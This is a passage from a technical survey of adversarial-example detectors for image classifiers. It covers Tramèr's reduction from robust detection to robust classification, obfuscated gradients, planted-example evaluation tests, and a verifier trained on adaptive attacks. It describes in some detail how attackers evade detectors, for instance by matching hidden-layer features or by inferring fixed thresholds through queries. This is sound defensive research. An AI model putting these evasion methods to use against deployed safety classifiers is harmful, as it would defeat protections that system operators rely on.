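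The leading principal components are not a random subspace, so they could contain far less than the expected 81% of the gradient's squared length if the classifier relies heavily on the tail. But the attacker has room to use a larger perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average $L_2$ size of 0.169 on CIFAR-10, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74. If the leading components held 10% of the squared length, the linear formula would give a size of 0.53. Their share would have to fall below about 1% before the attack needed more than 1.74.

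An attacker can even change the tail without changing the score, because the score measures only the variance of the 573 coefficients, and raising some while lowering others can leave that variance unchanged. In general, a small change $\delta$ alters a smooth score $s$ by about $\nabla s\cdot\delta$, which is zero for every $\delta$ perpendicular to the score's gradient. One score therefore leaves 3,071 directions free, and 51 separate scores would still leave 3,021. This estimate breaks down for larger changes. A score is also harder to avoid if it responds to the directions the classifier relies on.

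An attacker can evade hidden-layer scores in a different way, because many images can have nearly the same features. If two images have the same features, any density or distance computed from those features is also the same. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that adversarial examples whose features match those of a benign image from another class can evade many detectors.

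### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Free directions help an attacker, but they don't prove that every detector must fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every image within ε of $x$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image.

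Given an input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches for an image $x'$ within ε/2 of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of $x'$.
3. If no such image exists, the classifier guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance ε, and an attacker has moved $x$ to a point $\hat x$ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search is bound to find something, because the original $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

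$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$, and $x'$ is within ε of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must also be correct. The classifier is therefore right about every image within ε/2 of $x$. By the same logic, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is not feasible for a neural network, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

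Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of an image it labels differently. The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the perturbation a defence can withstand, provided computing time is unlimited. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this well. On CIFAR-10, one such detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% that one such classifier had at 4/255.

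### What strong claims imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false positive rate, its share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. By the theorem, a classifier with the same robust accuracy must exist at half the budget, and Tramèr compared this figure with the best classifiers then available. These are some of the detectors from earlier sections:

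| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any known. One of them reported good results on MNIST at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. With that budget, an attacker could often submit a real image of a different digit.

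The comparison extends results against a few fixed attacks to every attack, though many of the detectors' designers had not tested whether the results generalize. Catching 95% of FGSM examples has no surprising implications unless someone claims that the detector would catch the same share of all attacks.

The theorem also doesn't rule out robust detection. A detector might really be a breakthrough, or unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, though Tramèr knew of no way to use that time. A detector can also pass the check and still not work. The 2019 detector *The Odds are Odd* passed because it implied an accuracy of 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented it.

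### When a failed attack proves little

A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Carlini and Wagner evaded the dropout detector reliably only on their second attempt, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to evade their own detector is weak evidence that nobody else could.

Most of these searches follow gradients, so they fail if the gradients are uninformative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes, all of which can arise in the detectors covered so far:

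- Some operations have no useful slope. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds colours, and a rounded value stays constant until it suddenly jumps.
- Randomness, as in dropout, makes the gradient from a single run a poor guide to the average.
- In a long chain of computations, such as a diffusion reconstruction, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, without exceeding the original perturbation budgets.

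They also listed five signs that an attack is not working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist for gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence was sound. Some defences that add noise inside the network can pass it even though their apparent robustness comes from uninformative gradients.

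A more direct test is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep all but the last layer of a classifier. For each test image, they train a new last layer to give one label to the image and its close neighbours and another to some points at the edge of the budget. Those points are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to show that the original defence works.

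When a defense includes a detector, the planted examples must be ones the detector accepts. An attack could pass this test while ignoring the detector, because a detector designed for a different task may rarely reject anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a second test that reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find examples the detector would normally flag. An adequate attack should pass both tests.

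The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed the planted-example test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Newer defences have the same problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a classifier that combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. But the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples, and better attacks cut the accuracy to 10.9% on 100 test images. The defence's lead developer found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that allowed changes ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples and check them with a separate program.

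### The lessons of 2017 and later practice

Carlini and Wagner ended their study of ten detectors by recommending that researchers use a strong attack, show that attacks designed against the detector fail, report both error rates, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors, even after contacting the researchers who built them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded this advice into a guide. The guide recommends that researchers state the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, because otherwise no experiment can refute their claims. It also describes tests against attackers who don't know about the defence as being of "very limited utility". Carlini and Wagner had included such attackers in their study only to show that some detectors fail even against them. They regretted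 not making this clear and asked others not to cite the study in support of such tests.

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all 13 defences they examined, each of which had code that was public or available on request. Researchers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked against every defence.

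Work on detection has been slower to change. FeatureLens in 2025 and AEGIS in 2026, for example, reported no attacks designed to evade them.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

*Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, follows the advice more closely. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. If $\hat y$ is the classifier's label for $x$, and $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gives to a label, the detection score is

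$$s(x) = 1 - p_v(\hat y \mid x).$$

An input is suspicious if the verifier's output indicates that the classifier's answer may be wrong. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of benign images exceed it.

The verifier learns from adversarial examples that fool the classifier, mislead the current version of the verifier and resemble the wrong class in the hidden layers. It learns to give them their original labels while imitating the classifier on benign images. To measure the resemblance, the researchers record an "activation signature" for each class, which consists of the usual levels of up to 256 hidden-layer values that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial examples. The finished detector doesn't use the signatures.

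Every attack tested targeted the classifier and the verifier together. PGD had an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner had an $L_2$ budget of 3.0. The last column shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector accepted.

| Dataset and attack | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 79.1% | 21.5% | 57.2% |
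| SVHN, PGD | 80.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| STL-10, PGD | 79.9% | 29.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ attack | 64.5% | 1.4% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, $L_2$ attack | 71.5% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, $L_2$ attack | 87.9% | 47.2% | 37.6% |

Two other $L_\infty$ attacks not used in training gave almost the same results as PGD. Older scores did far worse when the attacks targeted them directly. A simplified Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.6% on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial examples nearly always looked more normal than benign images.

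The improvement came from training the verifier on attacks. Without that training, its AUROC against PGD fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in one CIFAR-10 experiment. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on benign images but slightly worse at detection. Without the signatures, its average AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 83.2%.

The size of the $L_2$ attack may partly explain the poor results against it. A change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image moves each value by about 14/255, well beyond the training budget. STL-10 photographs are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so at full size the same change moves each value by only about 5/255.

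The CIFAR-10 result is credible because it easily passes Tramèr's check. With 5.6% false positives, 57.2% missed attacks and a 7.0% ordinary error rate, the robust accuracy is at least 30% at 8/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% at 4/255. But by the converse theorem, an impractically slow detector built from that classifier would also reach 79% at 8/255.

### Inputs outside the premise

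The off-manifold hypothesis concerns small changes that push an image away from natural data. Some inputs that cause errors don't fit this description, so even a perfect detector based on the hypothesis would miss them.

A visible patch, for example, may be a photograph of a real object, with normal statistics of its own. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover patches, because patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Two 25-pixel patches in opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image are both small, but a single square patch covering both would need all 1,024 pixels. Patches aren't necessarily easy to detect just because the theorem doesn't cover them.

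Attackers may also have no reason to keep their changes small. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, which only has to evade the classifier and keep working. They call small-perturbation budgets a highly limited model of real threats, but a useful one, because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. A system that withstands small changes can still fail against an attacker who photographs an object from many angles and submits an unaltered picture that the classifier gets wrong.

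In the STL-10 tests of *Learning to Verify*, the detector missed most of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The classifier mislabelled about 266 of every 1,000 unaltered photographs, and the detector flagged about 53. Even if every flagged photograph was a mistake, about 213 errors per 1,000 photographs would have got through. The attack tests start only from images that the classifier labels correctly, so they leave out the mislabelled photographs.

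### The defenders' replies

Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that a detector can be useful even if attackers can evade it, because evasion forces them to make larger and more visible changes. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they required adversarial examples to have class probabilities about as concentrated as those of benign images. This requirement raised the average $L_2$ size of the changes from 0.43 to 1.38, and the search for such examples failed on 17% of the images.

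Evading a detector as well as fooling the classifier takes larger changes to the input, and how much larger varies a lot between detectors. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large to evade the dropout detector, but only 34% larger to evade a detection network attached to the classifier's hidden layers. People could not see the changes in either case. Requiring larger changes protects a system only if they make the attack noticeable or are larger than the attacker can make.

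Defenders also point out that many attackers don't know how the detector works. Even a weak detector may stop someone who runs standard attack software unaware of the detector. But relying on secrecy is risky. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker the classifier and a separately trained copy of the detection network, 84% of the adversarial examples also evaded the defender's version, and making the changes 28% larger raised this to 98%.

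Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by submitting queries. Random choices made anew for each input meet this standard. A fixed set of principal components probably doesn't, because an attacker with similar images can compute nearly the same ones. A fixed threshold is also hard to keep secret if the attacker can submit images and see which ones the system rejects.
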